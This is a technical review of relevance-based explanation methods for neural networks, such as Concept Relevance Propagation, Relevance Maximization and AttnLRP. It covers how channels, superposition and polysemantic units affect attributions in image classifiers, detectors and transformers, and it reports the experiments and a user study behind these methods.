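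$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc}\, R_j(x \mid \theta).$$

The fraction is the basic LRP rule. The symbol $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum either keeps a unit's relevance or sets it to zero. In a convolutional layer, this applies to a channel at all its positions. If a layer has no conditions, all its relevance is passed on.

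Conditions work like an "or" within a layer and an "and" across layers. Relevance may pass through either of two channels listed for the same layer, but it must meet the conditions in every layer that has them. For example, if the conditions are "dog" at the output, "fur" in one layer and "fine lines" in the layer below, only relevance that passed through all three is kept.

In the original two-channel example, stripes and ears each had a relevance of 1 for "cat". The condition set {cat, stripes} keeps the 1 at the top left and deletes the ears' 1 at the bottom right. The stripes' relevance then continues down to the pixels. A map for a channel in the last layer of VGG-16 therefore has the resolution of the image, while gAP's map for the same channel has 14 × 14 positions.

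Adding up the relevance in any layer below the mask gives the channel a score:

$$R^l(x \mid \theta) = \sum_i R^l_i(x \mid \theta).$$

If the rules conserve relevance, this score equals the channel's relevance at its own layer. The total can correct a misleading impression from the heat map. In one image of a dog, the "eye" channel produced a more intense spot than the "fur" channel, but "fur" had the higher total because its relevance covered many more pixels. Summing over only one region of the image ranks the channels by their contribution from that region. Achtibat and colleagues used this to find the channels behind a bright band in a heat map for "safe", and found that they responded to a watermark that appears in images of several classes.

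Each condition set needs only one modified backward pass, and a graphics card can process many sets at once. For a version of VGG-16, computing maps for a few top channels took less than a second, and computing them for all 512 channels of one layer took 8 to 12 seconds, depending on the card.

### What the network used to recognise a Northern Flicker

Achtibat and colleagues examined how ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, classified one photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. They had trained the network further on 200 bird species. The ordinary heat map highlighted the head, above all the black eye and a red stripe. Heat maps highlight the head or upper body for almost every bird, so this one hardly explained why the network classified the bird as a Northern Flicker. It also didn't show whether the stripe's colour or shape mattered.

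CRP divided the evidence among the channels of one middle layer. Two of the top five channels responded to dots, and their relevance came from the torso. One responded to a red spot and another to black eyes, both on the head, and the fifth responded to elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture contributed most, although the ordinary map had highlighted the head. The reference images for the "red spot" channel were all red, which suggests that colour mattered.

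The researchers also drew a concept atlas, which divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and colours each patch according to the channel with the most relevance there. "Red spot" was the second most relevant channel on part of the tail, where the bird has a thin red line that is easy to overlook.

The same method can raise doubts about a correct answer. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a man standing in water "swimming trunks", but the five most relevant channels in its last convolutional layer responded to his upper body, skin and hair, and to the water, rather than to the trunks. The network may have learned to recognise the usual setting of swimming trunks, though five channels out of 512 are too few to show that it made no use of the trunks themselves.

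### Composition graphs

To find what a channel depends on, CRP keeps the relevance that passes from it to each channel below and adds it up over all positions. With $i$ and $j$ now standing for channels, $(p,q)$ for positions in the upper layer and $(u,v)$ for positions in the lower one,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{u,v} \sum_{p,q} R_{(u,v,i) \leftarrow (p,q,j)}.$$

Sorting the lower channels by this number shows which ones supported channel $j$ most for this image and class. A concept composition graph shows the strongest links as lines, where wider lines mean more relevance.

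Achtibat and colleagues drew such a graph for a VGG-16 channel that they named "animal on branch". For a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, part of the channel's relevance went to lower channels for horizontal wood and for brown, knobby surfaces, and part went to channels for colourful feathers and threads. The channel thus combined evidence from the bird and its perch. A graph for "leopard" was more worrying, because much of the support from a channel named "animal in dry grassland" came from the vegetation. That channel's most important sources were trees, leaves, grass and straw, although a channel for spots also contributed.

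A single backward pass is enough for one step of the graph. If the same pass continued further down, it would mix the relevance from all the channels in between, which is the problem CRP was meant to solve. To keep the routes apart, the procedure masks each of the top channels in the next layer in turn and runs a new pass for each. The number of passes grows with every level, so composition graphs, like gAP's trees, show only a few of the strongest branches.

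### How many channels a prediction depends on

Such a selection leaves out more when relevance is spread across more channels. Achtibat and colleagues measured this spread for VGG-16 on 250 random ImageNet photographs. In the last convolutional layer, the top 58 of 512 channels held 85% of the positive relevance on average, and the top 100 held 95%. About 300 channels contributed nothing to a typical prediction. Showing the top five channels therefore presents only a small part of the evidence, but a complete account would need far fewer than 512.

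They then removed channels, starting with the most relevant, by setting their activations to zero. Removing 14 channels reduced the network's confidence by 85%, and removing 20 reduced it by 95%. These channel counts are smaller than 58 and 100 partly because removing the channels takes away evidence for the class but leaves evidence against it.

When they instead removed the least relevant channels first, confidence stayed above 15% of its original value until only about four channels were left. This result is less impressive than it looks because the least relevant channels include those with negative relevance. Removing the negative ones raises the score, which can hide the loss of weak supporting evidence. The experiment also used only photographs that the network had classified with a probability above 50%, so the result may not hold for uncertain predictions.

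The choice of layer also matters in a ResNet, because shortcut connections carry activations past some layers and relevance can bypass those layers too. In ResNet-34, one layer held about 52% of the relevance on average, and another held only 0.6%. Removing every channel in the low-relevance layer left the network with more than 80% of its confidence. An analysis of that layer could therefore rank its channels correctly and still explain almost nothing about the prediction.

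### Choosing reference images by relevance

A number and a heat map show how much a channel contributed and where, but not what it responds to. The usual remedy is activation maximization, which collects the images that activate the channel most. Relevance Maximization, or RelMax, instead collects the images in which the channel contributed most to an output. For every image $x$ in a dataset, it computes either the sum or the maximum of the channel's relevance,

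$$T_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta) \quad \text{or} \quad T_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid \theta),$$

where $i$ runs over the positions in the channel. It then sorts the images by this value and keeps the top few, often eight.

Activation maximization and RelMax differ because a strong activation may have little effect on the rest of the network. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ from two channels. One image gives $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 6$, so the unit is inactive and neither channel receives relevance through it. Another gives $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, so the unit has an activation of 2 and $x_1$ contributes to later layers. For channel 1, activation maximization ranks the first image higher, while RelMax ranks the second higher. Across the units of one ResNet channel, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.111 between average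 activation and average relevance.

The images that activate a channel most don't always show what the network uses it for. In the first layer of the bird classifier, green images activated one colour channel most, so activation maximization suggested a green detector, but RelMax returned yellow images. The filter's weights make green raise the activation and blue suppress it, while red barely affects it. Yellow light mixes red and green, so it also activates the channel strongly, and the later layers used the channel for yellow feathers. Another channel, in VGG-16, responded to coarse patterns. Bananas and artichokes were among the classes that activated it most, but the network used it for the scales of alligators and crocodiles.

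RelMax also depends less than activation maximization on the arbitrary choice between summing a channel's values and taking their maximum. For one VGG-16 channel, RelMax found underwater and seaside scenes either way. Activation maximization found them with the sum, but with the maximum it mostly found the legs of long-haired dogs.

Relevance is calculated for a specific class, so RelMax can also collect separate images for each class that uses a channel. One channel contributed most to "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". The images for these classes showed red berries, red stripes, and red combs or wattles, respectively. Grouping the images by class makes the shared property easier to see than in a single set of unrelated objects.

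Whole photographs can mislead a viewer about what a channel responds to, so the procedure crops each image to the area that could have influenced the most relevant unit. It then computes a CRP map for the crop and blacks out everything below 40% of the map's maximum. In one set of uncropped photographs, a red dot on a bird's head and a blue spark from a drill stood out, but the channel responded to stripes on the bird's breast and to hair-like sparks. Achtibat and colleagues admit that the photographs misled them too.

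RelMax favours images that the network classified confidently, because relevance is a share of the class score and a higher score means more relevance to distribute. The top images also show a channel when it is most influential, which may not be how it usually works. Sometimes the images do not make clear what each channel contributes, as with the four of the top five channels that pointed to the face in a photograph of a koala.

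The images need to be prepared only once, in advance. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, ranking the images took 21 to 27 minutes, and cropping and masking them took another 28 to 50 minutes.

### CRP and gAP on the same unit

CRP and gAP can express the same evidence on different scales. In the two-channel example, gAP divides the stripe unit's activation of 4 into 3 from dark lines and 1 from soft texture. CRP with the basic rule divides the unit's relevance of 1 in the same proportions, giving 0.75 and 0.25.

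The two results differ only by a constant factor. Since relevance under the basic rule equals activation times gradient in a ReLU network, the relevance that an active unit passes to input $i$ is

$$\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = z_{ij}\, g_j,$$

which is gAP's contribution $z_{ij}$ multiplied by the gradient of the class score with respect to the unit. Here the gradient is 1/4. Starting LRP from the unit's activation instead of the class score would reproduce gAP's 3 and 1 exactly.

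The results differ in more important ways when relevance is negative or when CRP uses a different LRP rule. One common alternative is the $z^+$ rule, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which passes relevance only along positive contributions.

| Inputs to the unit | Relevance of the unit | gAP | CRP, basic rule | CRP, $z^+$ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
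| 3 and 1 | −1 | 3 and 1 | −0.75 and −0.25 | −0.75 and −0.25 |
| 5 and −1 | 1 | 5 and −1 | 1.25 and −0.25 | 1 and 0 |

In the second row, the unit counts against the class. gAP still assigns positive contributions to dark lines and soft texture because they activated the unit. A reader who forgot that the branch began with a negative contribution could mistake dark lines for evidence of "cat". CRP keeps the negative sign at every step, whereas with gAP you have to multiply by the gradient separately to recover it.

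In the third row, the smoother $z^+$ rule leaves out the input of −1, even though that input lowered the unit's activation. This omission affects much of the published evidence for CRP, because Achtibat and colleagues used $z^+$ in every convolutional layer except the first. A channel in their networks' last convolutional layer can still receive negative relevance, since the fully connected layers above it use the epsilon rule. For example, in a photograph of a remote control, a channel for laptop keys received negative relevance, although it was one of several active "button" channels. But below that layer, the graphs do not show which channels suppressed another.

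The methods also differ in how much of a channel they follow. gAP continues only from the unit at the channel's peak, while CRP passes on the relevance of every position. For the car seen from the side, CRP therefore explains the wheel channel's evidence at both wheels, and a slight change in the photograph that moves the peak should hardly affect CRP's graph. Following every position also makes CRP better suited than gAP to textures and backgrounds.

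Following every position also makes the lower branches depend on the class. For a single unit, changing the class can change the amount and sign of the relevance but not each input's share of it. But a whole channel can have most of its relevance at the front wheel for one class and at the rear wheel for another. CRP then gives more weight to the lower channels that are active at the wheel with most of the relevance.

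CRP shares some of gAP's limitations. Channels whose positive and negative relevance cancel still drop out of the ranking, and the basic rule still misses evidence duplicated across two channels.

### Testing the explanations on people

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps people find a fault in a network. They trained two versions of VGG-16 on photographs. For the first, they added a thick black border only to photographs from 30 of the classes, so the network learned to use it as a clue. For the second, they added the border to all the photographs, so it gave no clue to the class. Cropping the border away lowered the class score by 31.2% on average in the first network and by 0.3% in the second.

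The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned 25 to each of five methods. Each person saw explanations for 14 photographs with borders, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. The methods were CRP, Grad-CAM, LRP, Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding patches of the image.

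With CRP, participants correctly said "yes" in 89.1% of the cases where the border mattered and "no" in 72.6% of the cases where it did not. The figures for Grad-CAM were 74.9% and 52.6%. For Integrated Gradients they were 53.7% and 49.7%, about what guessing would produce. Participants also rated their own confidence and the clarity of the explanations:

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
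|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

People did best with CRP, although they rated it the least clear, and were most confident with the method that helped them least. CRP's low clarity rating makes sense because its participants had to study four channels, each with its own heat map and reference images, instead of a single map. These results suggest that explanations shouldn't be judged by how much users like them.

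CRP is built on LRP, so the gap of 24 percentage points between them must come from what CRP adds to the display. It adds separate maps and reference images, and in this study it also added a short text label for each channel. A program called MILAN suggested the labels, and the researchers refined them where they thought necessary. Everyone in the CRP group saw labels, and no one in the other groups did. If a label mentioned a border or a frame, a participant could have answered correctly without understanding the maps. The study therefore shows that the maps, reference images and labels together work better than a single heat map, but not how much of the benefit comes from tracing relevance through channels.

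Participants also knew what to look for because they were asked about the border, which was large, simple and always in the same place. An investigator looking for an unknown fault would have to notice that one channel among hundreds was suspicious, and might not have a word for what it responded to. The researchers list this prior knowledge and the participants' varying expertise as subjects for later studies.

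### Segmentation and object detection

Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, and object detectors draw labelled boxes. An ordinary heat map tends to repeat these outputs, because the evidence for a bus lies mostly on the bus. Tracing relevance through separate channels can show which parts or properties of the bus mattered, and whether the network used anything around it. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) extended CRP to these networks as L-CRP.

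The extension mainly changes the starting point. For segmentation, L-CRP assigns a relevance of 1 to every output pixel that the network labeled as the chosen class and 0 to all others, so the labeled pixels count equally however confident the network was about each one. The user can also start from a smaller region, such as the wheels of a bus. For detection, L-CRP starts from the class score of a single predicted box. It leaves out the box's coordinates, so it explains why the network classified an object as a horse but not why it placed the box where it did.

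Dreyer and colleagues used ablation to test the ranking of channels in four networks, two for segmentation and two for detection. In all four, and with each of the three LRP rules they tried, removing the channels with the highest relevance damaged the output more than removing those with the highest activation. A channel can be active because of another object in the picture, so activation is an especially poor guide when a scene contains several objects. The gamma rule did best in one segmentation network, the plain gradient in the other, and the epsilon rule in both detectors. The researchers preferred gamma as a compromise, because it needed relatively few channels to account for 80% of the attribution (between 18% and 42% of a layer) and its scores varied less than epsilon's.

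They then used the maps to check whether the networks relied on the background. For each channel and class, they computed a context score, the share of the channel's positive relevance that falls outside the object's mask or box. To test the score, they replaced the backgrounds of 60 detections with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The two measures had correlations of 0.55 to 0.80 across the networks. Scores based on activations correlated slightly less well and greatly overestimated the use of context. The test is partly circular because it compares one measure of relevance with another rather than with the network's output.

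A case involving frisbees gives more direct evidence. L-CRP showed that YOLOv6, a widely used detector, relied on channels for dogs when detecting a frisbee. When Dreyer and colleagues edited the dog out of a photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Removing the dog channels inside the network lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in the others. The network had learned to use dogs as evidence for frisbees, although the average effect was modest. The edited photograph alone would have suggested a larger effect, perhaps because that frisbee was unusually hard to detect or because the editing changed something else.

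Removing the channels for people hurt surfboard detection more than removing the channels for surfboards hurt the detection of people. In the training data, 97% of the pictures with surfboards also contained a person, but only 5% of the pictures with people contained a surfboard. People were therefore a more useful cue for detecting surfboards than surfboards were for detecting people.

### LRP for transformers

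Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, contain operations that the basic LRP rule does not cover. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. In its attention layers, each token collects information from the others as a weighted average,

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the information from token $i$ and $a_i$ is the weight it receives. In a convolution, the weights are fixed after training. Here the network computes them from the input, so both factors carry evidence.

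This breaks the conservation of relevance. Multiplying activation by gradient assigns $a_i v_i$ to the weight and another $a_i v_i$ to the information, so the total doubles. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali and colleagues proposed solving this by treating the attention weights as constants and giving all the relevance to the information. The result shows what a token received but not why the network attended to its source. AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half the relevance to each factor, so it can trace both.

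The weights come from a softmax, which needs a rule of its own. If the inputs to the softmax are $x_i$, its outputs are $s_i$, and these outputs have relevance $R_i$, AttnLRP assigns the inputs

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \Big( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \Big).$$

This is the straight-line approximation of the softmax, and it does not conserve relevance among the inputs. Suppose the two inputs are 2 and 0, and the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none. The first output is about 0.88, so the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing. The remaining 0.76 goes to the constant term of the approximation. When one token gets nearly all the attention, almost no relevance reaches the inputs of the softmax, even though they determined the attention weights. Layer normalisation rescales a token's activations to a standard range. AttnLRP's third change is to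 pass relevance through this step unchanged, as LRP does with a ReLU.

With these rules, a backward pass assigns relevance to a transformer's inner units as well as its tokens. These units include the neurons in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A neuron has one activation per token, much as a channel has one per position, so a mask like CRP's can select a neuron across all tokens. Relevance Maximization can also be used, with passages of text in place of reference images. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues tested AttnLRP on language models such as LLaMA 2 and on vision transformers, and used it to find neurons that had contributed to a model's next word.

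Later work has used LRP to trace computations between inner units. A standard method for this, activation patching, runs a model on two similar prompts, copies one unit's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. It needs a separate run for every unit, so researchers often estimate the change from gradients instead, but the estimate can be poor in large models. *RelP* (2025) replaces those gradients with coefficients from LRP. On a task where a language model must complete a sentence with the right person's name, its estimates came closer to the results of patching than the gradient-based ones did.

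## Whether one channel stands for one concept

gAP and CRP produce one map per channel, and people read each map as the map of a concept, such as fur or an eye. That reading assumes that the channel responds only to fur and that no other channel carries evidence about fur. Achtibat and colleagues adopted this assumption "for simplicity" when they defined CRP, although they also wrote that concepts generally involve sets of channels. The arithmetic works without the assumption, because a channel's contribution to the class score is the same number whatever the channel means. But the label that a reader gives to the number may be wrong.

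Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) object in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* that methods extending Grad-CAM and LRP to the inside of a layer "ignore the core problem of superposition". By superposition they mean that one channel can capture more than one concept, and their own method looks for concepts in patterns across all of a layer's channels. Other researchers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean that a layer holds more concepts than it has channels. A method that can handle channels with mixed meanings may not be able to handle such a layer.

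### Superposition, distributed representations and polysemantic channels

Three terms describe how channels and concepts can fail to match:

- A **polysemantic channel** responds to several unrelated concepts, such as dogs and mazes.
- A **distributed representation** spreads one concept over several channels, so no single channel carries all the evidence for it.
- **Superposition** is the storing of more concepts than a layer has channels.

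*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that superposition explains polysemantic units. Its small ReLU networks had to store more features than they had dimensions, such as five features in two dimensions. A network can do this if few features are present at once, because features that share a channel then seldom interfere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are therefore the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need their own directions.

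Superposition and polysemantic channels often occur together, but neither requires the other. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that toy networks with superposition also form units with a single meaning. A layer with enough channels for all its concepts can still mix several in one channel, because nothing forces training to give each concept its own channel.

A distributed representation doesn't require superposition either. A network might recognise a car from a wheel channel and a windscreen channel, each with one clear meaning. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this "composition" and distinguishes it from superposition. Composition isn't a problem for gAP and CRP, which report a wheel and a windscreen, but channels with mixed meanings are.

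### Two concepts in two channels

Suppose concept A raises two channels to 3 and 1, concept B raises them to 1 and 3, and the class score is the first channel minus the second. A alone gives a score of 3 − 1 = 2, and B alone gives 1 − 3 = −2. If both are present, the activations add, so both channels reach 4 and the score is 0.

| Concepts in the image | Activations | Contributions of the channels | Contributions of the concepts |
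|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 1 | +3 and −1 | A: +2 |
| B | 1 and 3 | +1 and −3 | B: −2 |
| A and B | 4 and 4 | +4 and −4 | A: +2, B: −2 |

In the last row, the two channels' contributions correctly add up to 0, but neither equals a concept's contribution. A reader who named the first channel "A" because A activates it most would think A contributed twice as much as it did. Even when A appears alone, it shows up in the channel maps as evidence both for and against the class.

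Ablation doesn't reveal the error. Setting the first channel to zero lowers the score from 0 to −4, which matches the channel's contribution of +4. But erasing concept A from the image changes the activations to 1 and 3 and lowers the score by only 2.

This means that gAP's agreement with ablation shows that gAP measures the effects of channels accurately, but can't establish what the channels mean. In *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition*, Cheng and colleagues fixed one VGG-16 channel at a time at its average activation and compared the change in the target with gAP's figure for that channel. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.985 for the step from the class score to the last convolutional layer and 0.895 for the lowest step.

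If A and B are in different places, an ordinary heat map shows them more accurately than separate channel maps do. At A's position, the contributions of +3 and −1 add up to +2, and at B's position, +1 and −3 add up to −2. The combined map is correct at both places, while each channel's map marks both concepts. If A and B are in the same place, the combined map shows 0 there and hides both.

Anyone who knew how A and B affect the channels could separate them exactly. For activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, the strengths of the concepts are

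$$s_A = \frac{3a_1 - a_2}{8}, \qquad s_B = \frac{3a_2 - a_1}{8}.$$

Activations of 4 and 4 give strengths of 1 and 1, and multiplying these by +2 and −2 gives the right contributions.

So far the example has polysemantic channels and distributed concepts but no superposition, because there are only two concepts. Adding a concept C that raises both channels to 2 changes this. Activations of 4 and 4 could then mean A and B together, or C at twice its usual strength, and the activations alone do not determine which. One way to choose is to prefer the explanation with the fewest concepts, which here is C, but that would be wrong if the image contained A and B.

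More channels make such mistakes avoidable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews theoretical models of how many channels a layer needs to avoid them. For a single linear formula to work for every combination of concepts, the number of channels must grow nearly as the square of the number of concepts. A search for the sparsest explanation can succeed with a number of channels proportional to the number of concepts.

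### How many channels have a recognisable meaning

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence for reading channels one at a time. It compares the image regions that produce the strongest 0.5% of each channel's activations with the labelled regions of 1,197 concepts in the Broden dataset. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the area shared by the two sets of regions, divided by their combined area, exceeds 0.04.

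People could also interpret most of the channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained here to recognise places. Raters looked at 15 highlighted image patches for each of the 256 channels, and for 194 channels they agreed with a description that people had written in an earlier study. For those 194 channels, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second set of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, raters agreed with the earlier description for 57 of 96 channels and accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few suitable names for simple patterns.

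Bau and colleagues then tested whether any mixture of the channels would look as meaningful as the channels themselves. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels. This mixes them without losing information, because the following layers could undo the rotation and classify exactly as before. The number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned many concepts, at least approximately, with individual channels.

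These results don't show that a channel has only one meaning. An overlap of 0.04 is a low threshold, and when a channel passed it for several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match.

A channel's label can help locate the part of an image that caused a misclassification. Cheng and colleagues used gAP to analyze an image of a dog that VGG-16 had classified as a cat with 99% probability. One channel supplied 32.3% of the "cat" score, and the channel that contributed most to it from the layer below peaked at the dog's ear. The image patches that activated this lower channel most were cats' ears. When the researchers covered the dog's ear, the network classified the image as a dog with 65% probability. This shows that the ear region affected the classification, but it doesn't test whether the channel responds only to ears.

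### Concepts that need several channels

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) studied how many channels a given concept needs, whereas Bau and colleagues had looked for the concept that matched a given channel. They expected more than one channel per concept because a network probably needs far more concepts than it has channels. For each of 682 Broden concepts, they trained a weighted combination of AlexNet's channels to outline the concept and compared it with the best single channel.

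The combination of channels did at least as well as the single channel for 75.7% of the concepts in the last convolutional layer and 91.6% in the first. When the task was only to decide whether a concept appeared somewhere in the image, the figure for the last layer was 88.1%. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects, for which the combination was hard to train.

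In the last layer, outlining a concept worked best with about 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. These numbers reflect the information in the channels, which may differ from the information the network uses. For example, a combination trained afterwards can draw on a channel that the network does not use to recognise a dog.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that looking only at the images that activate a channel most strongly can make it seem a dependable detector when it misses many examples. In many photographs of dogs, the best single channel for "dog" didn't overlap with the dog at all, often because none of its activations reached the threshold. A combination of channels still produced sensible outlines for most of the photographs they examined.

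Single-channel labels are still somewhat informative. For about 82% of the concepts in the last layer, the channels that outlined the concept best on their own also tended to receive the largest weights in the combination. A channel labelled "dog" therefore probably contributes to recognising dogs, though it may represent only part of the concept.

The same study found that about 15% of channels in AlexNet's first layer were each the best match for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was inevitable, because every concept had to have a best match and there were 10.7 concepts per channel. Concepts that share a channel may also be related. One channel in the last layer matched sheep, cows and horses, and the images suggest that it responded to the torso of a grazing animal.

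One of the watermark channels that Achtibat and colleagues found in VGG-16 is harder to classify, because the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. It could be a single detector for thin white strokes or a channel that stands for three concepts. Either way, removing it to stop the network from relying on watermarks might also make the network worse at recognising pumas and spiderwebs.

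### Channels that respond alike but count differently

In gAP, Cheng and colleagues merge the maps of channels that may share a concept. They reduce each contribution map to a mask of its strongest areas and, when two masks overlap by more than 0.9, keep only the one with the larger contribution. They found few such overlaps in the lower layers of VGG-16 but many in the higher ones. They also list representations spread over several channels as a limitation of their tests, because removing channels one at a time can miss their combined effect.

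Channels that are active in the same places can affect a classification differently. Achtibat and colleagues found a cluster of channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that all responded to buttons, including channels 7, 94, 357 and 446. In a photograph of a remote control, all four were active in similar places. But channels 7 and 94, whose reference images showed round buttons, received positive relevance for "remote control", while channel 357, which responded to keyboard layouts, received negative relevance. For a laptop, this was nearly reversed. Channel 446 had little relevance in either case but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard".

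A single "button" label would have hidden the differences that the network used to tell these classes apart. Merging by contribution, as gAP does, is safer than merging by activation because it takes the target class into account. But gAP could still merge channels 7 and 94 for a remote control and hide any difference between them that matters for another class. The button example covers only a few channels and classes, so it shows that such differences exist but not how common they are.

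### Finding subspaces from relevance

A concept that involves several channels corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of activation across those channels. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) look for directions that matter to a class and then divide LRP relevance among these directions instead of among channels.

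Let $a$ be the list of activations at one position and $c$ the list of relevances divided by activations. Under the basic LRP rule, $c$ is the gradient. The relevance of a direction $u$ of length 1 is

$$R_u = (u^{\top} a)(u^{\top} c),$$

the activation along the direction multiplied by the model's response along it. If the directions are perpendicular and cover the whole layer, their relevances add up to the total relevance of the channels.

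Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the directions with the highest average relevance over a set of images. It resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions with the largest average squared activation when the data are not centred. Unlike PCA, PRCA can leave out a strong pattern if the class score doesn't depend on it. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the layer into several subspaces, or groups of directions. It favours subspaces that are highly relevant in at least some images and discourages solutions in which one subspace has nearly all the relevance. For "basketball" in VGG-16, four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

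Chormai and colleagues tested the maps by removing the most relevant image patches first and tracking the class score. A lower average score means the map ranked the important patches higher. On VGG-16, the best single PRCA direction scored 5.36, compared with 7.67 for the most relevant single channel and 5.97 for the whole layer. On that network, one mixture of channels represented the class's evidence much better than one channel did. On ResNet-18, the direction scored 3.80 and the channel 3.98, a difference well within the reported margin of error.

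The DRSA test removed patches from four maps in parallel. On VGG-16, where lower scores are better, DRSA scored 2.81, subspaces built from Network Dissection's labelled channels scored 3.36, and random subspaces scored 4.07. Since random subspaces also beat the single map's 5.97, much of the gain came from having four maps rather than from the meaning of the subspaces. On NFNet-F0, a newer network, a version of DRSA that used only activations did just as well.

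The test gives higher scores to maps that highlight different places, so it provides little evidence about concepts in the same place, such as irises and wrinkles. Each of the four subspaces in VGG-16 also had 128 dimensions, so each could represent many concepts.

Perpendicular directions also give wrong values when concepts overlap. In the example with A and B, suppose one direction points along A and the other is perpendicular to it. When both concepts are present, the directions receive +3.2 and −3.2. These are closer to the true +2 and −2 than the channels' +4 and −4, but still wrong because B points partly in A's direction.

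PRCA and DRSA learn the directions for a class from 500 of its training images, so the same "outfit" subspace applies to every basketball photograph. But the heat maps and relevances still describe one image at a time.

### Splitting a channel by what feeds it

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) keeps the channels but gives a polysemantic one several labels. It is based on the idea that a channel that responds to both dogs and mazes should receive its input from different lower channels in each case. For each of the 100 images that activate a channel most, PURE multiplies the activations in the layer below by their gradients, much as gAP does. It then clusters the resulting lists of contributions. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron" with its own reference images, and PURE assigns a new image to the closest cluster.

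In ResNet-50, PURE separated printed letters from orcas in one channel, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs in another. Dreyer and colleagues measured the improvement with CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. By this measure, images within PURE's clusters were more alike than images within clusters based on activations. Activations reflect everything in a photograph, so two images could end up in different clusters because of an aeroplane or a boat, even when the channel responded only to vegetation on the horizon in both.

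The CLIP measurements also give a rough idea of how many channels have more than one meaning. Of the 2,048 channels in the layer, a few hundred became much more coherent after splitting, while most seemed to have one meaning already. This supports reading many channels individually, at least in this layer of this network. But the count covers only the strongest activations, where channels look most coherent, and it depends on how CLIP measures similarity. For example, one channel responded to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, which count as different concepts under CLIP but may function as one in the network.

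PURE does not solve the example with A and B. Suppose different lower channels detect the two concepts, and an image contains both. The first channel's activation of 4 then consists of 3 from A and 1 from B. PURE assigns the image to the closer cluster, A, and so attributes the whole contribution of +4 to A. It likewise attributes the second channel's −4 to B. PURE selects one meaning for a channel in each image instead of dividing the channel's contribution among several meanings. It also doesn't combine the channels over which a single concept is spread.

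The clusters come from images of many classes and describe what a channel responds to, but each explanation still covers the prediction for a single image.

### Merging CRP maps by factorisation

Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Less Is More*, start from the opposite difficulty, which is that CRP gives too many maps. ResNet-34 yields about 8,000 for a single photograph. Their method takes the maps of the 300 most relevant channels and writes each as a row of pixel values in a matrix $M$. It then approximates the matrix as

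$$M \approx WH,$$

where $H$ contains ten new maps, $W$ records how much of each new map goes into each original one, and neither contains negative numbers. Channels whose relevance falls in the same places end up sharing a map.

To test the result, the researchers outlined the features that an expert guide uses to identify five bird species, in 60 photographs of each species. They then measured how well the best map from each method overlapped with each feature. The 300 CRP maps scored highest on average, but the ten merged maps came close, even though a larger set has more chances to contain a good match. The ten most relevant CRP maps did much worse because they often highlighted the same feature.

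The method's reliance on location is also its main weakness. Two concepts in the same region produce similar maps, and factorisation tends to merge them even if different channels detect them. The method combined the White-crowned Sparrow's orange beak and black-striped crown, and split the Bohemian Waxwing's two white wing stripes into separate maps. In both cases it may have reflected the network's own grouping, but the experts' outlines aren't enough to tell. The new maps also contain no negative values, so they cannot show concepts that count as evidence against a class, such as concept B in the example.

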